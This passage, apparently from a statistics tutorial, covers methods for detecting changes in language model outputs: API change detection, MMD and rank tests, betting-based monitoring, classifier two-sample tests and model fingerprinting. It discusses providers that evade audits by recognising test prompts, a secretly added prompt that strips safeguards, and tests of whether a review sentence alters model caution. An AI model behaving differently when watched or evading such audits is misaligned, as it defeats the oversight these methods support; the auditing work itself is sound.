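| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | $332 |
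| Gao and colleagues' MMD test | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | $146 |

The log-probability method is clearly more sensitive to small changes than the MMD test. It may also be more sensitive than the algebra questions, though the intervals overlap, and it costs less than a thousandth as much.

The team then tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Two declined to give details, and one of those said it changes its systems regularly. In at least one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

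The main limitation is that the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the hosted models available to the study through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, rounding errors make the model alternate between the two, and a tiny change to its weights breaks the tie. On a prompt without a tie, the model gives the same token before and after a small change.

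To find ties, the team sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those with more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later collects three more answers to each. If the ties are even, the three new answers to a prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance. The probability that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

With hourly tests, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A temperature-zero version of the MMD test achieved 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 hosted models changed persistently. One of these changes also appears in the public log of the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

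A dishonest provider could recognise repeated test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. To address this, Zhu and colleagues ask the provider each question once, using ordinary user prompts, and compare the answer with 100 answers from a local copy of the genuine model. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local model. If the provider's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.73. When the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard test checks whether they are.

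They simulated a provider that replaces a share of the genuine answers with answers from a quantized model, and averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 100%:

| Replacement | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

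Neither test reliably detects 8-bit weights. Both used 100 requests to the provider, but the rank test used 100 different prompts and the MMD test only 10, so some of the rank test's advantage may come from the wider range of prompts. The rank test also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4.1.

These tests suit a customer who wants to know whether a provider has changed anything. A test that can detect a single step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no user would notice, and a one-token answer to the prompt "x" can't show whether the model has become more cautious about loans.

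### Changes to the prompt

In June 2025, Rauba and colleagues applied the same idea to changes in the prompt. Their *distribution-based perturbation analysis* takes k responses to the original prompt and k to the edited one, and converts each response to an embedding. It then measures the similarity of every pair within the original set and every pair between the two sets. The statistic is usually the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two distributions of similarities.

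The earlier example can use word matches instead of embeddings. The three pairs within the baseline have similarities of 2, 2 and 1. Of the nine pairs between the conditions, two have a similarity of 2, five have 1 and two have 0. The divergence between the two collections of similarities is 0.22.

To get a p-value, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the responses and recalculate all the similarities. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be wrong, because each response contributes to several of them. The method tests one prompt at a time, so an experimenter with 40 prompts gets 40 p-values and has to correct for multiple comparisons.

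Comparing embeddings makes the test less sensitive to rewording than comparing words would. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which should count as the same advice. A nonsignificant result therefore means only that the test found no change in meaning as measured by the embeddings.

The method also ignores similarities within the edited set, which the MMD includes, so it can miss a large change. Suppose a model recommends repaying and investing equally often under the baseline, but always recommends repaying after the edit. Half the pairs within the baseline match, and so do half the pairs between the two sets, so the statistic tends to zero as the experimenter collects more responses. The exact-match MMD, however, is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Swapping the roles of the original and edited prompts would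 also reveal the change, so the analysis is worth running in both directions.

### Checking results as they arrive

Suppose the company deploys its assistant and tests a fresh batch of responses every week at the 5% level. With this many comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%, even if nothing changes. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the new batch, also raises the false-alarm rate, to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten. The rate rises in a one-off experiment too if the researchers keep adding samples and retesting until the result is significant.

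*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) notes that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if monitoring continues indefinitely. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often this happened in streams of evaluation results where nothing had changed. A test applied repeatedly to the most recent results raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one data set and 67% from another.

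*Testing by betting* lets the company check for a difference after every response. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two conditions differ. Before each new pair of responses arrives, the gambler chooses a bet that would break even on average if P = Q. By Ville's inequality, if P = Q, the probability that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The company can therefore check as often as it likes and declare a difference when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire period.

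For example, the company could ask one question at a time under both conditions and bet 40% of its wealth that the review sentence makes the answer more cautious. If only the answer with the review sentence is cautious, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the baseline answer is cautious, it is multiplied by 0.6. If both answers are cautious, or neither is, the wealth stays the same. After nine changes towards caution and two away from it, the wealth would be 1.4⁹ × 0.6², or about 7.4, so the company would continue testing.

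A test that can be stopped at any time generally needs more data than a conventional test planned for a single look. If the share of cautious answers rises from 55% to 62% on every question, even the best fixed bet takes about 600 pairs to reach a wealth of 20 at its average rate of growth. The conventional test has an even chance of detecting the same change with about 380 independent pairs. If the share rises from 55% to 85% instead, the best fixed bet takes only about 30 pairs.

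*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network to choose the bets. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1 for a property such as toxicity. The network learns from earlier responses which scores distinguish the two models, and bets on the next batch before receiving any data from it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared models with themselves, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

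They also added a tolerance, so the test raises an alarm only if the two distributions of scores differ by more than a chosen amount. In a translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's scores, which is similar to using a placebo. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model trained for many languages, and the test detected a difference larger than the tolerance in nearly every run after 100 samples. The test can detect only changes that affect the chosen score, and it is not designed to find rare behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger.

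Betting also helps with choosing a kernel. A narrow measure, such as the share of cautious answers, is sensitive to the change the company expects but can miss others, while a broad one needs more data to detect anything. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler change the measure as data accumulate, as long as the gambler chooses each measure before seeing the response it will be tested on. On three real data sets, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate.

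Their method compares each new response with a set of responses collected before monitoring began. A gambler who started long before a change might have lost most of their money by the time it happened, so a new gambler starts at each response, and the monitor adds up all the gamblers' wealth. This changes the guarantee on false alarms. They still happen eventually, but with a threshold of 1,000, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 responses. The guarantee strictly holds only as the initial set becomes very large, although 30 responses were enough in their experiments.

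## Training a classifier to tell conditions apart

A kernel test requires someone to choose in advance what makes two responses similar. A classifier can instead learn from examples which features distinguish the conditions. If it then matches new responses to the correct condition more often than guessing would, the two conditions produce different distributions of responses.

### The classifier two-sample test

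Friedman proposed this kind of test in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out its statistical properties. For model A and the review sentence, their procedure would have five steps:

1. Label each response with its condition, using equal numbers from both.
2. Shuffle the responses and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that a response came from the review condition.
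4. Guess "review sentence" for every test response with an estimate above 50% and "baseline" for the rest, then calculate the share of correct guesses.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing at random would produce.

The split is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data and so label every training response correctly, even if the review sentence had no effect.

If P = Q, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on new responses. The number of correct guesses among n independent test responses then follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, so the accuracy has a mean of ½ and a standard error of 1/(2√n). With 400 test responses, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If the classifier is right 56% of the time, z is 6/2.5 = 2.4, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.008. The test is one-sided because only an accuracy above 50% suggests the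 classifier has found a difference.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level is approximately

Φ[(ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and 0.82 is half the one-sided threshold of 1.645. With a true accuracy of 56%, the power is 78% with 400 test responses and 52% with 200. Setting aside more responses for testing therefore helps, but it leaves fewer for training, which can lower ε. A simple classifier needs less training data but may miss complicated patterns.

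### From accuracy to total variation distance

The accuracy also gives information about the size of the difference. Let A be the set of responses for which the classifier guesses "review sentence". It is right about a review response with probability Q(A), and about a baseline response with probability 1 − P(A). With equal numbers from the two conditions,

accuracy = ½ Q(A) + ½ [1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)].

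The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. The best possible classifier chooses A to make Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible, by guessing "review sentence" for every response that is more probable under that condition. Therefore

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance.

In the earlier example with bold, intermediate and cautious answers, the review sentence raised the probability of an extreme answer from 20% to 80%. The total variation distance is 0.6, and the best possible accuracy is 80%, which the simple rule achieved.

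A trained classifier is usually worse than the best possible one, so its true accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. A true accuracy of 56% would mean a distance of at least 0.12, so the probability of at least one event, such as "the response ends with a caveat", must differ by 12 percentage points or more between the conditions. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound to compare the traffic conditions in different road tests of self-driving cars.

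The measured accuracy is an estimate of the classifier's true accuracy. With 400 independent responses, the 95% lower limit for an observed accuracy of 56% is about 52%, which guarantees a distance of only 0.04.

An accuracy near 50% sets no upper limit on the distance. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, give an example where the best possible accuracy is 65%, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.3. Their classifier still scored about 50% when it had too few samples or too simple a neural network.

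How well a classifier can separate the conditions also depends on its input. If it receives each response together with its question, and every question contributes equally to both conditions, the relevant distance is the average of the distances between conditions on each question. If it receives only a label for the response, such as "cautious", without the question, opposite changes on different questions can cancel out.

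### When the test responses share questions

The p-value of 0.008 assumes 400 independent guesses. If the responses come from 40 questions, with ten responses each, that assumption can fail badly.

The error is greatest when each question appears under only one condition. Suppose all the baseline test responses come from 20 questions and all the responses with the review sentence come from 20 others. A classifier that associates mortgages with the review sentence will make the same guess for most of the ten answers to a mortgage question, so its guesses will tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between guesses on the same question is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.8 points, and the p-value rises to 0.11. If the ten guesses always agreed, the company would have only 40 independent observations, and the p-value would be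 0.22.

The company's crossed layout prevents this error. Each question has five responses from each condition, so a guess based only on the subject is right for five of the ten. If the review sentence had no effect on any question, 2.5 points would, if anything, overstate the chance variation.

Even then, a p-value based on 400 guesses applies only to those 40 questions. To draw a conclusion about questions in general, the company should calculate the accuracy for each question and treat the 40 accuracies as its data. If their standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is 25/√40, or about 4 points, and the p-value is about 0.07. The 95% lower limit for the accuracy then falls below 50%, so the lower bound on the distance between the conditions is no longer above zero.

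### Splits, shuffled labels and null tests

The company should also keep all the responses to each question together, in either the training set or the test set. If each question appears under only one condition, a random split of the responses would let the classifier learn which topics belong to which condition. It could then score nearly 100% on the test set even if the review sentence had no effect. In a crossed layout, the classifier could still learn that "repay half now" is more common with the review sentence for one question. That may be a real difference, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a new question.

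With only 40 questions, the company can use *cross-validation*. It divides the questions into five groups of eight, trains a classifier on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test set. Each response gets one prediction, from a classifier that was not trained on any response to the same question. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) used this method to test whether a classifier can recognise commercial AI systems by their answers about brands, and averaged the results over 30 ways of dividing the prompts.

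Holding out one response at a time would unbalance the training set. Removing one review response from a balanced set leaves 199 review responses and 200 baseline ones, so a classifier that has learned nothing and always guesses the more common label would guess "baseline" for the held-out review response. The reverse would happen with a held-out baseline response, so the classifier would be wrong every time. Splitting by question keeps both the training and test sets balanced.

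The five classifiers in a cross-validation share most of their training data, so their results are not independent and the binomial formula is only approximate. A more reliable check is to shuffle the condition labels within each question, repeat all the training and testing, and count how often the shuffled data give an accuracy as high as the real data did. With a single split, shuffling only the test labels is enough because the classifier is already fixed. In a cross-validation, every response is used for training at some point, so the classifiers must be retrained after each shuffle. Żatuchin used a simpler classifier for this check because retraining the main one 200 times would have taken too much computing.

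Shuffling the labels also shows what accuracy to expect by chance, which may differ from one divided by the number of classes. In one analysis, Żatuchin summarised groups of answers using 12 statistics, such as the average number of brands named, and trained a classifier to distinguish four systems. It was right 66.5% of the time. Guessing among four equally common systems would give 25%, but with shuffled labels the average accuracy was 33.7%, and accuracy exceeded 46% in 5% of the shuffles. Chance accuracy was higher because the systems contributed unequal numbers of summaries and two of them appeared in only one subject area.

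Like other shuffling tests, the shuffled-label check can't detect faults in how the company collected the responses, such as software that left out the space at the start of each response in one condition. To look for them, the company should train a classifier to distinguish the baseline from its repeat. With 400 independent responses, its accuracy should be about 45% to 55%. Clearly higher accuracy means that something other than the condition differs between the two runs.

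The company should use only the training questions to make all its choices about the classifier, including which features to use, how long to train and where to set the threshold. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that researchers can do as much tuning as they like within the training set. But if the company tried 20 useless classifiers on the same 400 test responses and kept the best, it would expect that one to have an accuracy of nearly 55%, assuming that the classifiers' errors were independent.

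### Accuracy, AUC and confidence

Accuracy depends on the threshold at which the classifier switches from one label to the other. Suppose it gives every baseline response a 30% probability of coming from the review condition and every review response a 40% probability. With a 50% threshold, it labels every response "baseline" and is right half the time, although its scores separate the conditions perfectly.

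The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. In this example every review response scores higher than every baseline response, so the AUC is 1. Accuracy, however, is more simply related to total variation distance and to how often someone using the classifier would be right.

Both measures discard some information about the classifier's confidence. Accuracy gives a guess made with 51% confidence the same weight as one made with 99%. A test that compares the average scores in the two conditions keeps this information. For each question, the company could subtract the average score of the baseline responses from the average score of the review responses. It could then analyse the 40 differences as it analyses its main measure, which would also account for the shared questions.

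Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, compared these methods with kernel tests. One task was to distinguish particle-physics measurements with and without Higgs bosons, and another was to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. The table shows the power at the 5% level, averaged over several sample sizes:

| Test | Higgs data | Handwritten digits |
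|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Simple kernel, with its scale tuned | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Kernel learned by a neural network | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The confidence test was only slightly better than the accuracy test on average, and with 5,000 Higgs samples it was worse (0.45 against 0.59). The simple kernel did better than both classifier tests on the Higgs data but clearly worse on the digits, where a uniform measure of similarity suited the images poorly.

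The learned kernel had the highest average power on both tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier fixes its whole decision rule on the training data, whereas a learned kernel fixes only the features to compare and still uses the test data to find how the two samples differ in them. Training the kernel to maximise the test's power improved the results further.

A classifier can detect differences between sets of texts more reliably than a standard MMD test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two methods on machine-learning conference articles from pairs of fields, such as neuroscience and deep learning. The classifier detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs, while the MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair.

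A kernel test is likely to have more power when there are too few responses to train a good classifier, or when the experimenter knows what kind of change to expect and can choose a kernel that measures it. It can also use every response for testing, unless some are needed to learn the kernel. With 400 responses from model A, a kernel test would probably be the better way for the company to establish that the distribution changed. The classifier is more useful when the company also wants to know how recognisable the change is in a single response.

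### Telling five chat models apart

Classifiers can distinguish the models themselves with high accuracy. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected responses from five chat models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They built a classifier by fine-tuning a language model that produces text embeddings, using 10,000 responses from each chat model for training and another 1,000 from each for testing. The classifier identified the right model from a single response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the choice was between only two of the models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%, depending on the pair.

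A classifier's accuracy can be so high partly because a long response contains hundreds of word choices, each of which may be slightly more typical of one model than another. Bischoff and colleagues show how such small differences add up, using two distributions that differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation in each dimension. A classifier separates them more easily as the number of dimensions grows.

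Related models are harder to tell apart. A classifier choosing among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. Much of the difference between models apparently comes from the last stages of training. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different companies on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

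They also kept the model fixed, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and changed only how it chose tokens. They compared four methods: always taking the most likely token, ordinary sampling, and two forms of sampling that exclude unlikely tokens. The classifier's accuracy in telling two methods apart ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, depending on the pair. Its accuracy in distinguishing five temperatures from 0 to 1 was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

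A true accuracy of 59.6% would mean a total variation distance of at least 0.19, which is far from negligible, though Sun and colleagues describe these results as only marginally better than chance. A classifier that could pool many responses might do much better. This experiment is probably a better guide for the company than the comparison of five chat models, because adding one sentence to a prompt leaves the model unchanged. It would therefore be more realistic to expect an accuracy near 60% than one near 97%, unless the responses mention the review.

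Sun and colleagues do not report whether they kept all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split, but their results on new prompts suggest that this made little difference. They trained classifiers to distinguish four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using responses to one of four collections of prompts, and tested them on responses to the other three. The collections included real conversations with users and prompts for writing educational texts. Accuracy was between 88.3% and 99.1% on the other collections, compared with 91.8% to 99.8% when the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

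To test how much the classifier relied on wording, they altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version. GPT-4o mini did the paraphrasing, translating and summarising.

| Version of the responses | Five chat models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
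| Same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

The models' choice of words is therefore usually enough to identify them, even without word order. But the classifier was nearly as accurate after paraphrasing and translation, which replace many of those words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' responses also differ in meaning. The evidence for this is less direct, because a paraphrase or translation can preserve the length of a response and the order of its points. Accuracy fell sharply on summaries, which lose much of that structure.

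### Results for newer models

Several 2026 studies, using different methods, found that newer models are also easy to recognise. Żatuchin collected answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, Grok, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. A simple classifier based on short character sequences identified the system behind a single answer 97.8% of the time on unseen prompts. Always guessing the most common system would have been right 31.5% of the time.

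An output limit had cut off 83% of Gemini's answers to one set of questions in mid-sentence, which could have helped the classifier identify Gemini. Żatuchin therefore used only the first 800 characters of every answer for this result. The classifier scored 98.1% on the full answers, so the cut-off endings had little effect on the score. However, it scored 95.8% using only layout statistics, such as the use of formatting, and the systems didn't all run under the same settings. The result applies to each system as deployed, including its search tools, and can't be attributed entirely to the underlying model.

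Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave about 800 open-ended prompts to models from eight families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. They also kept all responses to a prompt together when splitting the data. Their classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Sun and colleagues reached 97.1%, but their classifier chose among only five models, was a more complex type, and had more than ten times as many training responses per model. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that models have become more alike.

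Their other results follow the same pattern as the 2024 results. Accuracy was between 61% and 72% for pairs of Llama models. After the researchers had the responses fully paraphrased and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters, the classifier still identified the family 55.9% of the time.

The newest models can often tell conditions apart without a specially trained classifier. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon identified the company behind texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with at least 98% accuracy. They rarely named the exact model, and usually named an older one from the same company instead. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026.

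Giving models the same role doesn't hide their identity either. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), models wrote political analyses in assigned roles. A trained classifier recognised even Gemini, the hardest model to identify, with an F1 score of 0.945.

### Why the condition needs a separate test in each model

Because models are so easy to recognise, a classifier trained on responses from several models at once can give a misleading answer about the condition. Suppose the company pools responses from models A and B, but the numbers are unequal:

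| | Baseline | Review sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 200 |

The classifier can predict the condition just from which model wrote the response, choosing "baseline" for A and "review sentence" for B. If it identifies the model correctly 97% of the time, it will be right about the condition 66% of the time, even if the review sentence has no effect. Such an imbalance can arise by accident, for example if one model refuses more often under one condition and the company discards the refusals.

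Shuffling the labels within each model and question would reveal the problem, because the classifier would still reach about 66% accuracy. Shuffling across the whole pool would break the connection between model and condition, so the expected accuracy would drop to 50% and the original 66% would look like strong evidence of an effect.

Equal numbers remove this shortcut, but pooling can still hide differences between models. Suppose a classifier recognises the review condition 80% of the time in model A and only 50% of the time in B and C. The pooled accuracy is 60%, the same as if the sentence had a modest effect on all three models. If the sentence makes A's answers longer and B's shorter, a classifier that uses only length might fail to separate the conditions in the pooled data, although it would separate them within each model.

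The company should therefore train and test a separate classifier for each model and report all three accuracies. It should apply the usual correction for multiple comparisons, and run a separate test before claiming that accuracy differs between models.

### Moving a condition classifier to another model

Once the company has a classifier for model A, it can test the same classifier on model B. This shows whether the review sentence changes the two models in similar ways. To avoid giving the classifier an advantage from questions it has already seen, the company should train it on one group of questions and test it on B's answers to another. Suppose the results are:

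| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64% | 59% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 63% | 50% |
| Model C | 51% | 51% | 58% |

If the standard errors are about 3 points, the classifiers trained on A and B each do better than chance on the other model. The sentence seems to change both models' outputs in a similar way, such as by adding caveats. The lower bound on total variation distance applies here too, because it holds for any fixed classifier, whichever model's outputs it was trained on. A true accuracy of 59% on model B would mean a distance of at least 0.18 between B's two conditions.

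The 50% for model C is harder to interpret. A classifier trained on C's own responses reaches 58%, so the review sentence probably changes C's answers. But C gives the cautious answer 96% of the time even under the baseline, so a classifier trained on A may label nearly all of C's responses "review sentence" and be right about half the time. The company can check the AUC, or reset the threshold using C's answers to the training questions. If the AUC is also close to 0.5, the classifier has detected no difference between C's responses under the two conditions that resembles the difference in A.

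An accuracy well below 50% can also be informative, because it suggests that the same feature differs in opposite directions in the training and test data. Żatuchin found this when testing a classifier on a different subject from the one it was trained on. When asked about brands in particular industries, two systems named an average of 3.0 and 3.9 brands per answer. When asked about gifts, the order was reversed, with averages of 8.4 and 0.9. A classifier trained on summaries of the industry answers assigned all 22 summaries of gift answers to the wrong system. A classifier that used the text of single answers still had a balanced accuracy of 90%, because the systems' style changed less between subjects than the number of brands they named.

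Settings can also prevent a classifier from transferring. One set of Żatuchin's queries used web search for every system and often asked for sources. When the classifier had no training examples from that set, it recognised none of Grok's 120 answers. The company should keep settings such as search tools and token limits the same when it moves a classifier between models. Otherwise, a failure to transfer could come from the settings.

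The classifier may transfer from A to B simply because both models react in the same way to any extra sentence, rather than because they share a reaction to scrutiny. To test for this, the company can train the classifier to distinguish A's responses under the review sentence from those under the placebo sentence, then test it on B's responses under the same two sentences.

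## How separability depends on the classifier and the number of responses

Whether two conditions are separable depends on the classifier and the number of responses, as well as on the conditions themselves. One classifier may fail to separate two conditions that another separates easily. A classifier that barely beats chance on single responses may be right nearly every time when it classifies a large group of them together.

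### Statistical difference and computational separability

Two conditions differ statistically if P and Q are not equal. They are computationally separable if some feasible procedure, one that a real computer could finish in a reasonable time, tells them apart. Cryptographers measure how well a procedure does this by its *distinguishing advantage*. If A is a procedure that reads a sample and outputs 1 or 0, its advantage in telling X from Y, as *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* defines it, is

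|Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1]|.

An advantage of 0.12 corresponds to an accuracy of 56% when both conditions contribute equal numbers of responses. The total variation distance is the largest advantage any procedure can achieve, but the best feasible procedure may achieve much less.

Encryption relies on the gap between what unlimited computing power could distinguish and what any known feasible procedure can. A program that stretches a random 128-bit key into a 256-bit string can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. Someone with unlimited computing power could list them all and recognise a truly random string almost every time, so the total variation distance between the program's output and random strings is nearly 1. For a well-designed program, nobody knows a feasible procedure that does noticeably better than guessing.

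The formal definition uses a *security parameter* n, such as the length of the key, and a pair of distributions Xₙ and Yₙ for each n. The two families are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every efficient algorithm D,

|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, ε(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and 1/n to any other fixed power.

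Some watermarks for language models are designed to be undetectable. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the secret key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even when the algorithm chooses the prompts. Such a watermark also does not change any efficiently computable measure of quality, because a change would reveal the watermark. No watermark can be undetectable to an algorithm with unlimited computing power. Gao and colleagues detected a watermark with their kernel test, so it evidently did not meet the *SoK* definition.

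### What a failed classifier shows

No experiment on a finite number of responses can establish computational indistinguishability, because the definition covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has tried, and describes what happens as n grows. The company has one model and two system prompts, so its comparison has no parameter n that it could increase.

*Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) also uses a version without n. A circuit of size s is a fixed network of s elementary logical operations, and two distributions are δ-indistinguishable for circuits of that size if none of them can tell the distributions apart with an advantage above δ. This version applies to a single pair of distributions, but it still covers far more circuits than anyone could test. Cryptographers usually support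 such claims by proving that breaking the scheme would also solve a problem they believe to be hard. For the effect of a sentence in a system prompt, there is no such problem on which to base a proof.

If a classifier fails to tell two models apart, a different classifier or different training data might still succeed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested text classifiers of the kind that Sun and colleagues had used to tell chat models apart. The classifiers were ineffective at telling four models from copies with 8-bit weights, and changing the training and test data didn't help. But each classification used a single text. Gao and colleagues' kernel test, which compared about 250 responses from each version, usually detected 8-bit weights in one Llama model, so the outputs of at least some 8-bit copies do differ from the original model's.

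Tests that pool responses also differ in power. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly adds a system prompt designed to remove a model's safeguards. Their rank test had more power than the MMD test and another standard test in all six comparisons, although the tests used responses from the same pairs of distributions.

### How small differences add up

Suppose 45% of answers are cautious under the baseline and 55% are cautious with the review sentence. Someone who sees one answer and guesses "review sentence" if it is cautious will be right 55% of the time. With k independent answers from the same condition, a better rule is to guess "review sentence" if more than half are cautious.

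Sahai and Vadhan, in *Manipulating Statistical Difference*, analyse this rule for any event whose probability differs by t between two distributions:

1. If the event has probability p under one condition and p + t under the other, the expected counts in k responses are pk and (p + t)k.
2. Put the threshold halfway between them, at (p + t/2)k.
3. The rule is wrong only if the count misses its expected value by at least kt/2.
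4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such a count strays, the probability of this is at most exp(−kt²/2).

The rule is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − exp(−kt²/2). With t = 0.1 and k = 600 responses, this lower bound is 1 − exp(−3), or just over 95%.

This guarantee is conservative. For shares of 45% and 55%, about 270 responses are enough for 95%, and 600 give about 99%. The guarantee is also useless for small groups, as Reyzin (2004) points out in *A Note On the Statistical Difference of Small Direct Products*. With t = 0.1, the guaranteed figure stays below 50% until k reaches 139.

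A second response can leave accuracy unchanged. Sahai and Vadhan credit the computer scientist Madhu Sudan with an example that matches the shares above. If both responses are cautious, or neither is, they point to the same condition. If only one is, they cancel out and the classifier must guess at random. Its accuracy is 0.55² + ½ × 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, which is still 55%. A third response raises it to 57.5%.

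The number of responses needed also depends on how common the event is. Suppose a remark about reviewers never appears under the baseline and appears in 10% of responses with the review sentence. The total variation distance is again 0.1, but a single remark now settles the question, and 22 responses are enough for an accuracy of 95%. The *squared Hellinger distance* captures this:

H² = ½ Σ [√P(y) − √Q(y)]², summed over all possible responses y.

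Marcussen and colleagues explain that the number of responses needed to tell two conditions apart is proportional to 1/H², up to constant factors, where H is the Hellinger distance between the two response distributions. H² is 0.005 for a remark that appears in 45% of responses under one condition and 55% under the other, and 0.051 for a remark that appears in 0% and 10%, so the rarer remark needs roughly a tenth as many responses.

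Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to telling machine-written text from human text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. If the total variation distance is 0.1, the best AUC for a single text is about 0.6, which had led others to call detection impossible. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that the AUC approaches 1 as the number of texts grows, so detection is possible whenever the distributions differ at all. This holds for the best detector, which calculates how probable the texts are under each distribution and picks the more probable source. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for human writing, so they establish a statistical difference, but a feasible detector may need many more texts.

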